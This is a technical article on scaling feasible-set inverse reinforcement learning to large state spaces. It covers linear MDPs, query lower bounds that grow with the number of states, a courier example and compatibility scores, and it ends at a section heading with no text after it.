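# Scaling feasible-set inverse reinforcement learning to large state spaces

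## Inverse reinforcement learning and the set of rewards that fit an expert

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but someone must first specify the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour of an expert, meaning an agent that already does the task well, and infers a reward function that would explain that behaviour. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell formalised it in 2000. Researchers have since applied IRL to driving, helicopter flight, robotics and medical decisions.

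Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because people are often bad at stating what they want and much better at showing it, as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) points out. A reward also still defines the task when the environment changes, whereas an imitator trained only to repeat the expert's actions has nothing to guide it.

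Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so one theoretical approach is to estimate all of them at once. This works when the environment has few states, but it has been an open question how to extend the approach to environments with very many.

### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP). Without its reward, an MDP consists of a set 𝒮 of S states, a set 𝒜 of A actions, a number of steps H (the horizon), a distribution d_0 over starting states, and transition probabilities p_h(s'|s,a), the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s at step h. A reward function r assigns a number r_h(s,a), here between −1 and 1, to each combination of state, action and step. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of choosing action a in state s at step h.

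This section uses one small example. A courier starts at a depot and makes two decisions, so H = 2. She first chooses between a road, which always leads to the town, and a track, which leads to the town or to a marsh with equal probability. When she arrives, she either sells her goods or rests, and the day ends. There are three states with two actions in each, so a reward consists of six numbers.

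The occupancy measure of a policy, d_h^π(s,a), is the probability that the policy has the agent in state s taking action a at step h. For a courier who takes the road and sells, it is 1 for (depot, road) at the first step and 1 for (town, sell) at the second. If she takes the track and sells wherever she lands, it is 1 for (depot, track), then ½ for (town, sell) and ½ for (marsh, sell). The return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

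J^π(r) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s,a) · r_h(s,a).

For a given policy, the return is a weighted sum of the reward's entries, so it is linear in both the reward and the occupancy measure. J*(r) is the highest return any policy reaches under the reward r. A policy is optimal for r when its return equals J*(r).

### Why more demonstrations do not settle the reward

Suppose the courier is an expert who takes the road and sells in the town every day. Nothing about her route is random, so every day looks the same. An observer with unlimited data learns her policy along this route perfectly but still cannot tell which reward she is maximizing. Four candidate rewards show why, where J^E is the expert's return.

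| Candidate reward | Road | Track | Sell in town | Rest in town | Sell in marsh | Rest in marsh | J^E | J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Track penalty | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marsh reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The courier is optimal under each of the first three rewards. She may care about sales in town, dislike the track, or care about nothing at all. The zero reward fits any expert, as *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) notes, so finding one reward that fits is trivial. Only the marsh reward is ruled out, because a courier with that reward would take the track.

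Rewards that fit the expert equally well can favour different actions once the environment changes. Suppose snow falls, and the road now reaches the town only three times in ten and otherwise ends in the marsh. Under the sale reward, the track is now better (a return of 0.5, against 0.3 for the road), but under the track penalty, the road is still better (0, against −1 for the track). An observer who sees the expert choose an action learns that it was best, but not how much worse the others were.

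### The feasible reward set

The oldest way to deal with this ambiguity is to use a rule to select one of the rewards that fit. Maximum-margin methods select the reward that separates the expert most clearly from the alternatives, while maximum-entropy methods select the one that makes the demonstrations most likely under a model of slightly random choice. Other methods use additional information, such as demonstrations from several environments or a person's comparisons between behaviours. A selection rule can pick the wrong reward, and additional information is not always available.

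Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, took a different course and made the whole collection of fitting rewards the thing to estimate. This collection is the feasible reward set:

R = { r : J^E(r) = J*(r) }.

A point in the courier's six-dimensional reward space belongs to R exactly when it meets two conditions. First, selling in town must yield at least as much reward as resting there. Second, taking the road and then selling in town must yield at least as much return as taking the track and then the best action in each place where the track can end.

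They studied the set partly to learn how errors in the estimated transitions and the estimated expert policy carry over into the recovered reward. If a rule selects a single reward, the answer depends on that rule. Working with the whole set postpones the selection, so the analysis measures how hard it is to learn from demonstrations, independent of any one rule. The set is also useful in practice. Someone who has only the sale reward will confidently send the courier down the track in the snow. With the whole set, they can see that the fitting rewards conflict and can plan for the worst of them.

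The early papers used a slightly stricter definition, which requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. That version has a convenient explicit form. A reward is feasible exactly when it can take the shape

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') − A_h(s,a) · 1{π_h^E(a|s) = 0},

where V is any function of state and step (zero after the last step), A_h(s,a) is any non-negative penalty, and the indicator 1{…} switches the penalty on only for actions the expert never takes. V turns out to be the value the expert still expects from a state onward, and the penalty is the loss from deviating. With V equal to 0 everywhere and a penalty of 1 on the track, the formula returns the track penalty. With V equal to 1 at the depot and in the town and 0 in the marsh, a penalty of ½ on the track and of 1 on resting in town, it returns the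 sale reward.

The two definitions can disagree when the expert never visits a state, such as the marsh. Suppose the reward is 1 for selling in town, ½ for resting in the marsh and 0 for everything else, and that the courier would sell if she reached the marsh. She is optimal under the definition based on returns, because her return is 1 and the best use of the track gives 0.75. The reward fails the stricter definition, because she should rest in the marsh. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) argue in *Offline Inverse RL* for the definition based on returns, because a policy trained on the learned reward will not visit the states the expert never visits either, and no record of her trips could show what she would do there. From here on, "feasible" has this sense unless stated otherwise.

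Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) still use this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, but they replace the perfect expert with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint on the reward, and the set of rewards that satisfy every constraint can only shrink as data come in.

### What it means to estimate a set accurately

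A learner never sees p or the expert's policy directly. It estimates both from samples and computes the set R̂ that would be feasible if the estimates were exact. To judge R̂ one needs a distance between sets, and the usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. Fix a distance d between two single rewards. Then

𝓗_d(R, R̂) = max { sup_{r∈R} inf_{r̂∈R̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈R̂} inf_{r∈R} d(r, r̂) }.

The distance between the true set and the estimate is the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to its nearest reward in the estimate, and the second is the same measurement taken from the estimate to the true set. Both are necessary because a learner that returned every possible reward would match each true reward perfectly and get zero on the first, while a learner that returned only the zero reward would get zero on the second.

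Suppose an observer of the courier estimates that the track reaches the town with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.5. Consider the reward that gives −½ for the road, ½ for the track, 1 for selling in town and −1 for anything else. With the true probability, the road returns −½ + 1 = ½ and the track returns ½ + ½ − ½ = ½, so the two tie and the reward is feasible. With the estimate, the track returns ½ + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the reward is not in R̂. The nearest reward in R̂ raises the road by 0.1 and lowers the track by 0.1. Changing the other entries cannot help, because the reward for selling in town is already at its maximum of 1 and the reward for the marsh is at its minimum of −1. No reward in either set needs a bigger shift to reach the other, so if d is the largest difference in any single entry, the two sets are exactly 0.1 apart.

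An algorithm is then (ε,δ)-PAC, short for probably approximately correct, if

P( 𝓗_d(R, R̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every feasible reward is within ε of some estimated reward, and vice versa. The sample complexity is the amount of data the algorithm needs to guarantee this.

For the stricter definition of feasibility, Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that good estimates of the environment and the expert do give a good estimate of the set. Their bound on the distance is 2ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

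(H − h + 1) · ( |1{π_h^E(a|s)=0} − 1{π̂_h^E(a|s)=0}| + ‖p_h(·|s,a) − p̂_h(·|s,a)‖_1 ).

The second term is the error in the transitions. For the courier it gives ρ = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and a bound of about 0.57, which is valid but loose. The first term concerns the expert. It is 0 if the learner knows correctly whether the expert ever plays an action and 1 if it does not, regardless of how often she plays it. An error about a single action in a single state is therefore enough to make the term 1, and this is the underlying cause of the difficulty in large environments.

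The theorem also requires that rewards can vary freely over states, actions and steps. The same paper gives an example with rewards restricted to depend only on the state, where two transition models differ by an arbitrarily small ε but the feasible sets are still at least 1 apart.

### Where the data come from

The difficulty depends on what the learner can query. With a generative model, it can choose any state, action and step and receive a sampled next state. This is usually paired with a similar oracle for the expert, which returns her action in any state the learner chooses. For example, an observer could ask the courier what she would do in the marsh. This setting gives the learner the most access, so anything proved impossible here is also impossible in the others.

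A forward model is closer to a real robot, or to a simulator that can't be started from any chosen state. The learner starts where d_0 puts it and can reach other states only by acting. It reaches the marsh only by taking the track, and then only half the time. Some states may be nearly unreachable, so the learner can't be expected to get the reward right in all of them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, therefore define the distance d as the average difference between two rewards along a policy's path, for whichever policy makes it largest. A state then counts only as far as some policy can reach it. They call their setting online, although only the exploration of the environment is live and the expert's demonstrations are a batch collected beforehand.

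A learner with a fixed dataset cannot explore. If the data are the courier's own trips, the track never appears in them, so the learner cannot find out where it leads, however many trips there are. This makes the feasible set uncertain too. A reward of ½ for selling in town and 1 for selling in the marsh is infeasible if the track ends in the marsh half the time, because the track would then earn 0.75 on average, against 0.5 for the courier's route. The same reward is feasible if the track always leads to the town. The data are consistent with both possibilities. Coverage is how much of the state-action space a dataset contains.

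A learner with a forward model and no reward needs another way to decide where to explore. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalised this problem in two phases. In the first, the agent runs episodes and records transitions without seeing any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be difficult, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. The same data must work for any reward, which suits IRL, where the candidate rewards arrive after exploration. This requires more exploration, with the number of episodes growing with S², a factor of S more than learning for a single reward known in advance. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies the same two-phase problem in the linear environments defined below, and also measures efficiency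 by the number of exploration episodes.

### The cost in small environments

A tabular MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the learner estimates separate numbers for each state-action pair. Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with a generative model, sampling every pair equally often recovers the stricter feasible set from about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Both the upper and lower bounds therefore grow with S, at most quadratically, and are useless for a helicopter or a car, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

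### Function approximation and linear MDPs

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. In a large environment, an agent may never visit the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others. Function approximation makes this possible by describing rewards, values or transitions with a limited number of parameters. Theoretical work often starts with the linear MDP.

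The definition most papers use comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The learner knows a feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. For every step h there exist a vector θ_h ∈ ℝ^d and a list μ_h of d signed measures over the states (weightings that may be negative), all unknown to the learner, such that for every s and a

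p_h(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩.

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The definition also requires that ‖φ(s,a)‖ be at most 1 and that ‖θ_h‖ and ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ each be at most √d.

Every tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA. Each state-action pair gets its own coordinate, and φ(s,a) is the vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The matching entry of θ_h is then r_h(s,a), and the matching entry of μ_h is the distribution p_h(·|s,a). The courier's world becomes a linear MDP with d = 6. This representation has no advantage over the tabular one, because its features do not connect one state with another.

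The gain comes when d is much smaller than SA. Suppose the courier has a thousand depots, each with its own routes, and every route leads to the town with some known probability q and otherwise to the marsh. The two features φ = (q, 1 − q) are then enough for the first decision, with one measure placing all its weight on the town and the other on the marsh. But the reward for choosing a route can now depend only on q, so no reward in this model can represent a courier's dislike of one track for its mud rather than for where it leads.

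Linearity pays off through the action value Q_h^π(s,a), the reward that policy π still collects on average after action a in state s at step h. Write V_{h+1}^π(s') for what it collects from the next state on. Substituting the definition gives

Q_h^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1}^π(s') dμ_h(s')⟩.

So for every policy, d numbers determine the action values at each step. Jin and colleagues used this in 2019 to find a policy within ε of optimal from roughly d³H⁴/ε² samples, with no explicit dependence on S. In the tabular case d = SA, which makes the bound cubic in the number of states, so features help only when there are few of them. The algorithm needs only the averages of value functions that planning uses. It does not learn the full transition probabilities, and could not do so in an infinite state space, because μ_h may have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

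Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, call the assumption "simple but strong", and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that linear transitions may be a strong requirement in practice. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, ranks the assumption as the strongest of the usual linear ones. It guarantees that every policy has linear action values and that one step of planning applied to a linear value function gives another linear function; *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) notes that the converse fails. The features must also be correct and known in advance. If the learner has to discover them, the setting is what *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls a low-rank MDP. Small departures from linearity do limited damage, at least in ordinary reinforcement learning. If transitions and rewards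 are within ζ of linear, the 2019 algorithm loses an extra amount of order ζdH².

The assumption links the transitions and rewards of different states, but it still lets the expert's actions change arbitrarily from one state to the next. In IRL, that alone makes the feasible set impractical to estimate in large environments.

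## Why the full reward set cannot be learned cheaply in large state spaces

In linear MDPs, the amount of data ordinary reinforcement learning needs does not depend on the number of states, S. Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning the feasible reward set lacks this advantage, since the number of times a learner must consult the expert still grows in proportion to S. In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues gave a fuller proof and extended the result to imperfect experts and other kinds of function approximation. Both proofs use an environment simple enough to work through by hand.

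### One feature and many villages

Suppose the courier starts each day in one of S villages, all equally likely. She takes either the road or the track, and the day ends, so H = 1 and transitions don't matter. The single feature (d = 1) is 1 for the road and 0 for the track in every village. A linear reward therefore has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and equals θ for the road and 0 for the track. In the papers' notation, the road is action a₁, the track is a₂, and φ(s,a) = 1{a = a₁}.

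A steady courier takes the road in every village. This is optimal whenever θ ≥ 0, so her feasible set is the interval [0, 1]. An odd courier takes the track in one village and the road in all the others. The track is optimal only if θ ≤ 0, and the road only if θ ≥ 0, so θ must be 0. There are S possible odd couriers, one for each village, and they all have the feasible set {0}.

The steady courier's set contains the reward θ = 1, and the odd courier's set contains only θ = 0. For a policy that always takes the road, these two rewards differ by 1 every day. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is therefore 1, regardless of the number of villages.

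The distance is this large because all the villages share the same θ, so the courier's choice in one village restricts the reward in every other. If each village had its own reward entries, the same odd choice would move the feasible set by only 1/S, because the distance weights each state by how often some policy can reach it, and the odd village comes up just one day in S. Function approximation is supposed to carry information between states, but here it also spreads a mistake about one village to all of them.

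### Counting the queries

Suppose the learner can ask for the courier's action in any village. Her policy is deterministic, so asking twice in the same village gives no new information.

Suppose the learner asks in fewer than S villages and the answer is always the road. The courier could be the steady one or one who is odd in a village where the learner did not ask. The learner must return the same set R̂ in both cases. The two feasible sets are at least 1 apart, so by the triangle inequality R̂ is at least ½ from one of them. If the required accuracy ε is below ½, R̂ is therefore wrong for at least one of the couriers.

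A learner could also pick villages at random and accept a small chance of error. Suppose it asks in m villages. When it faces the steady courier, it must return a set close to [0, 1] with probability at least 1 − δ. An odd courier gives exactly the same answers if the learner misses her odd village, so the learner then returns the same set. Averaged over the S places where the odd village could be, this happens with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − m/S). Each time it happens the learner is wrong, so the probability can't exceed δ. Rearranging gives

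m ≥ S · (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.1, the learner has to ask in about 89% of the villages. The 2025 theorem gives a bound of S, which is correct when δ is below 1/(S + 1). For a larger fixed δ under ½, the bound is a constant fraction of S, and the 2024 theorem states only that the number of queries is at least proportional to S. In both cases the bound grows linearly with S, even for a learner with only a batch of recorded trips.

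### When only the zero reward is left

The odd courier is an extreme case of a more general problem. In a linear MDP, the best achievable action values at step h have the form ⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ for some vector w_h of d numbers. A reward is feasible when the expert's actions have the highest such value in every state she visits, apart from states that together have probability zero. Together with the transitions, the vectors w_h determine the reward's own parameters. To find a feasible reward, one therefore needs a single w_h at each step that ranks the expert's actions highest in all the visited states at once. Every visited state s, with an action a^E that the expert takes and an action a that she does not, adds the constraint

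⟨φ(s,a^E) − φ(s,a), w_h⟩ ≥ 0.

A large environment can impose millions of these constraints on d numbers.

Lazzati and colleagues (2024) compare two sets of features at each step, those of the actions the expert takes in the states she visits and those of the actions she rejects there. They conclude that if no hyperplane separates the two sets at any step, the feasible set contains only the zero reward. For the steady courier, the sets are {1} and {0}, and any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them. For an odd courier, both sets are {0, 1}, so no threshold separates them.

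Another example in the paper keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the features. An expert in two states always plays a₁. If the feature marks a₁ in both states, any θ from 0 to 1 explains her behaviour. If it marks a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, only θ = 0 does. So if the feasible set contains only the zero reward, the features may be wrong for this expert, and she may still have a goal.

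The condition is too strong as worded, because a separating hyperplane uses one threshold for all states, while optimality only compares actions within the same state. Suppose the road has feature ⅓ and the track 0 in one village, and the road has feature 1 and the track ⅔ in another. A courier who takes the road in both has accepted {⅓, 1} and rejected {0, ⅔}. No threshold separates these sets, but θ = 1 makes the road better by ⅓ in each village. The reward is forced to be zero only when no nonzero θ satisfies all the constraints on feature differences within states. For an odd courier the differences are +1 and −1, so only θ = 0 satisfies both constraints and her example still holds. The lower bound is also unaffected, since its proof computes the two feasible sets directly.

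### Imperfect experts and wider classes of environment

People rarely act optimally, so the 2025 paper also considers an expert whose loss J*(r) − J^E(r) lies between known bounds L and U. With L = 0, the steady courier's set becomes [−U, 1], and an odd courier's set becomes [max(−1, −US/(S − 1)), min(1, SU)]. Because the two sets differ, Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the learner again needs at least S queries.

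This extension is weaker than it looks. With U = 0.1 and 1,001 villages, both sets reach up to 1, and their lower ends are −0.1 and −0.1001. In general the gap is U/(S − 1) once S is large, so it closes as villages are added. The instance then forces S queries only on a learner that wants an accuracy finer than the gap. The same happens when L is above zero. (For large S, the paper's formula also leaves the point θ = 1 in the odd courier's set, but her loss there is only 1/S, which is below L.)

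When L = 0 and the cap U is positive, the gap closes because the expert's loss scales in proportion to the reward. If the loss under some reward slightly exceeds U, shrinking the reward slightly brings the loss back under the cap, so a small error in the estimated loss moves the edge of the set only a little. Shrinking does not help when U = 0, because a positive loss stays positive however small the reward. The difficulty in large environments therefore comes from setting U = 0, which requires the expert to be exactly optimal.

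If the expert is exactly optimal, the bound also applies to every class of environments that contains linear MDPs. An algorithm that works for every environment in such a class must also work for the courier's villages, where it needs about S queries. Some of these classes are defined by low Bellman rank, which means that the errors of candidate value functions can vary across policies in only a few independent ways. Others are defined by a class of functions with low eluder dimension, which means that only a short sequence of inputs can keep producing values that the earlier ones left undetermined. Either property is enough for efficient reinforcement learning, but not for learning the full reward set with far fewer than S queries.

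In linear mixture MDPs, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known models with unknown weights, and the rewards have no structure. Lazzati and colleagues only sketch a proof for this case. A learner that has not seen the expert act in some state can't tell which action should have the higher reward there, and observing other states doesn't help. If the distance is the largest difference in any entry, one missed state is enough to spoil the estimate. If it weights states by how often a policy reaches them, the learner may skip some states, but at most a fraction of about 2ε, so the number of queries still grows with S.

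### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent estimates w_h from the states it has visited. In a new state, it multiplies the features of each action by w_h and picks the action with the highest value. It chooses its own policy, so it doesn't have to learn what somebody else would do in that state.

In IRL, the expert's policy is given as an input. The linear MDP assumption restricts the transitions and rewards, but it implies only that the policy is optimal for some linear reward. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, which is linear, so the assumption does not restrict the expert's policy.

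One could object that the proof relies on this loophole, because only the zero reward explains the odd couriers' behavior. An observer who is sure that the courier's reward is nonzero could rule them out. A single query would then be enough, since a courier who takes the road in any village must have θ > 0 and will take it everywhere.

A variant with three features avoids this objection. The villages are spaced evenly around a circle. The road's features are the village's two coordinates and a constant, scaled so that the feature vector has length 1, and the track's features are all zero. The reward for taking the road is then a linear function of position, so a straight line separates the villages where the road is worth taking from those where it is not. Because the villages lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. Every odd courier therefore has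 a non-zero reward under which she strictly prefers everything she does.

The sets are still far apart. One reward in the steady courier's set assigns 1 to the road in every village. A reward that fits an odd courier must be zero or less at her odd village and zero or more at the villages on either side. With many villages, this forces it to be nearly zero around the odd village and to rise gradually towards the opposite side of the circle. No entry can exceed 1, so its average is at most about ½. The two sets are thus at least about ½ apart, and the counting argument works as before for any ε below about ¼.

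The objection has some force. In this variant, an odd courier's preference in her odd village shrinks roughly as 1/S² as villages are added. Assuming that the expert always loses at least a fixed amount by deviating would exclude her, but that assumption is about the expert and does not follow from the linear MDP.

The bound also describes a worst case. Every learner that asks too few questions fails on some expert, but the bound does not establish how common such experts are. The mistake can also be harmless by other standards. If the learner misses the odd village and returns θ = 1, the courier loses only 1/S a day under that reward, yet the Hausdorff distance is 1. A score based on the expert's loss can avoid the bound because it treats this mistake as small.

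### What changes when the learner knows the expert's policy

The dependence on S disappears if the learner already knows which states the expert visits and what she does in each. Then only the transitions are unknown, and the linear assumption does restrict those. Lazzati and colleagues give a three-stage algorithm for this case.

1. It runs an existing method for reward-free exploration.
2. It fits the unknown measures μ_h to the recorded transitions by least squares, which gives an estimated transition model p̂.
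3. It returns the set R̂ of all rewards under which the expert's known actions have the highest value in the states she visits, computed as if p̂ were the true model.

The proof pairs up the rewards in the two sets. Take any reward r in the true feasible set, and define r̂ by

r̂_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) V*_{h+1}(s') − Σ_{s'} p̂_h(s'|s,a) V̂*_{h+1}(s'),

where V* is the best achievable value under p and r, and V̂* is the same under p̂ and r̂. The correction cancels the error in the transitions, so every action has the same value in both models. The expert's actions therefore still rank highest, and r̂ belongs to R̂. The distance between r and r̂ is just the error that p̂ makes when it predicts the average value of the next state. In a linear MDP, the learner can bound this error from the features of the state-action pairs it has explored. The pairing works in the other direction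 as well, but only because both sets use the same expert policy. A wrong belief about a single action would break it.

With a reward-free exploration algorithm from 2022, the number of exploration episodes is at most of order

H⁵ · d · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. With the older exploration method from *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the order is H⁶d³·log(1/δ)/ε². Neither contains S. The result serves mainly to locate the difficulty, since nobody could run the algorithm as written. The set it returns is infinite, and in a continuous environment the algorithm also requires, as an input, every set of states that matches the expert's visited states up to probability zero.

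Learners seldom have this much knowledge of the expert. In small environments, they can get it by exhaustive sampling. If the expert is deterministic, existing algorithms query her action once in every state at every step. If she randomises, they assume that she plays each of her actions with probability at least π_min, and they need a number of samples proportional to 1/π_min. With a fixed dataset, they assume that she has probability at least d_min of visiting each state-action pair she can reach, and the number of episodes grows as 1/d_min. The visiting probabilities at any one step add up to 1, so 1/d_min is at least the number of pairs she can visit at that step. In a large environment, the number of episodes therefore depends on S again, through d_min.

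Picking one representative reward from the set can involve the same requirement. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a formula for a central member of the feasible set, but estimating that reward correctly is equivalent to identifying exactly which states and state-action pairs the expert visits.

When the expert is a person, demonstrations also take that person's time, and it is impossible to ask a driver what they would do in every possible traffic situation. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object that a robot handles, but every demonstration requires a skilled human operator. Their method chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations so that it needs fewer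 of them.

### Assumptions that might remove the dependence on S

An appendix to the 2024 paper examines two further assumptions that might be enough if linearity is not. Both require some quantity to vary smoothly from state to state.

The first assumption is that, for any fixed action, the features in two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. This does not help, because the road in the courier's villages has the same feature everywhere, so the example already satisfies the assumption for any L and the lower bound still holds. Smooth features let the learner predict the value of an action in a nearby state, but not which action the expert takes there.

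The other assumption applies to the expert. It requires that the features of her chosen actions differ by at most L times the distance between the states:

‖φ(s, π_h^E(s)) − φ(s', π_h^E(s'))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s'‖.

The learner can infer the expert's action in every state after asking for it in only some of them. Let Δ be slightly less than the smallest non-zero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. The learner chooses a set of states such that every state lies within Δ/(2L) of one of them, and asks for the expert's action only in those. In any other state, her action is the one whose features are closest to those of her action at the nearby chosen state. No action with different features can be equally close, because the two would then be at most Δ apart, which is less than the smallest non-zero distance.

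The number of queries is now the number of states needed to cover the space at that radius. This number does not depend directly on S, but if a state consists of k continuous measurements, it grows roughly as (L/Δ)^k. In a continuous environment, Δ can also shrink to zero, and the method then fails. Lazzati and colleagues also find the result unsatisfactory because the learner still reconstructs the expert's policy exactly, and the extra assumption only reduces the number of queries needed to do so.

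A different kind of assumption links the expert's behaviour directly to the reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a soft-optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value (including a bonus for randomness in later actions) and β sets how random the expert is. In the courier example, such an expert takes the road with probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ/β}) in every village. An observation from any village therefore provides information about θ, and the number of villages does not matter.

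For linear rewards with d parameters, the squared error in the estimated parameters has been shown to fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When transitions are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, the constant is βd, up to a factor that depends on δ. This result does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, but it assumes that the learner has access to the environment's transitions and that different parameters lead to different behaviour.

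However, the guarantee is for a single reward, and it relies on the expert's mistakes, because the learner infers how much worse an action is from how often she takes it. A courier who never takes the track makes no mistakes to learn from, and no finite θ reproduces her behaviour exactly. The feasible set assumes no such model of error, so the learner has to find out what the expert does in each state.

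### A set that no program can list

A feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so even a learner with unlimited data could not list them all. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the feasible set is only a theoretical tool.

In small environments, a program can describe the feasible set without listing its members. Two numbers describe the steady courier's interval [0, 1]. More generally, Kim and colleagues write the feasible set of a finite environment as a polytope, a region defined by a finite number of linear constraints. A reward belongs to the set if we can assign values to the states that satisfy two conditions. Each state's value must be at least what any action there earns, including the discounted value of the states that follow, and the average value at the start must equal the expert's return. A standard solver can test a given reward against these conditions, or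 search the polytope for the reward that is best by some further criterion.

But the description grows with the environment. It needs one value for every state and one constraint for every state-action pair, so with continuous states it becomes infinite too. It also includes useless rewards. Kim and colleagues require the entries of a reward to be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward, but a constant reward still satisfies every constraint. A solver that only looks for a feasible point may well return it.

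## Scoring a reward by how close it makes the expert to optimal

A reward under which the expert loses a thousandth of a point and a reward under which she loses everything are both outside the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure the loss instead of only checking whether it is zero. Their non-compatibility score is

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r),

the return that the expert gives up if r is her reward. A high score means a poor fit. With rewards between −1 and 1 over H steps, every return lies between −H and H, so the score lies between 0 and 2H. Among the four candidate rewards for the courier's two-step trip, the sale reward, the track penalty and the zero reward all score 0, and the marsh reward scores ½.

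### Muffin, cake and soup

The 2024 paper illustrates the score with an expert who chooses once among a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She likes the muffin slightly better than the cake and hates the soup, so she eats the muffin. An observer considers two wrong guesses about her reward. One puts the muffin and the cake in the wrong order, and the other reverses her tastes.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | J* | J^E | Score |
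|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The near-miss reward describes her tastes almost correctly, while the reversed reward gets the worst possible score for a single choice. The feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin the best option.

### Compatible sets

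The compatible set at threshold Δ contains every reward that scores at most Δ:

R_Δ = { r : C(r) ≤ Δ }.

Raising the threshold can only admit more rewards. For 0 ≤ Δ ≤ Δ' ≤ 2H, the sets are therefore nested,

R = R_0 ⊆ R_Δ ⊆ R_Δ' ⊆ R_2H,

starting with the feasible set and ending with all rewards.

In the muffin example, a reward belongs to R_Δ if neither the cake nor the soup beats the muffin by more than Δ. The muffin is best in a third of random draws of the three numbers between −1 and 1, so the feasible set fills a third of the space of rewards. The compatible set fills 33.8% of it at Δ = 0.01, 43% at Δ = 0.2 and 79% at Δ = 1.

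A reward r belongs to R_Δ exactly when J^π(r) − J^E(r) ≤ Δ for every policy π. Each policy gives one linear constraint on the reward. The feasible set has the same constraints with 0 in place of Δ, so the compatible set is the feasible set with every constraint loosened by Δ. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) describe this enlargement as the tradeoff for learning efficiently.

### An expert with a known range of error

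The 2025 paper also defines a score for an imperfect expert whose loss under her true reward lies in a known range [L, U]. The score is the distance from her loss under r to that range:

C^{L,U}(r) = min over x in [L, U] of |C(r) − x|.

The score is L − C(r) if the loss C(r) is below L, zero if it is between L and U, and C(r) − U if it is above U. When L = U = 0, this is the original score.

Suppose the muffin eater's choices may fall short of optimal by up to 0.05, so that L = 0 and U = 0.05. The near-miss reward now scores 0 and the reversed reward scores 1.95. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already used a cap of this kind, adding imperfect experts with a known maximum loss to the usual optimal one. With L = 0, the rewards that score zero are exactly those in R_U. An observer can therefore treat a positive threshold as tolerance for either a reward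 that fits badly or an expert who makes mistakes.

A positive L penalises rewards that make the expert's choice exactly optimal. If the observer knows that her choice fell at least L = 0.005 short of optimal, any such reward scores 0.005. This includes the zero reward, which the original score can never penalise. The penalty is small, though, and any threshold of L or more still accepts the zero reward.

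### Why the score escapes the lower bound

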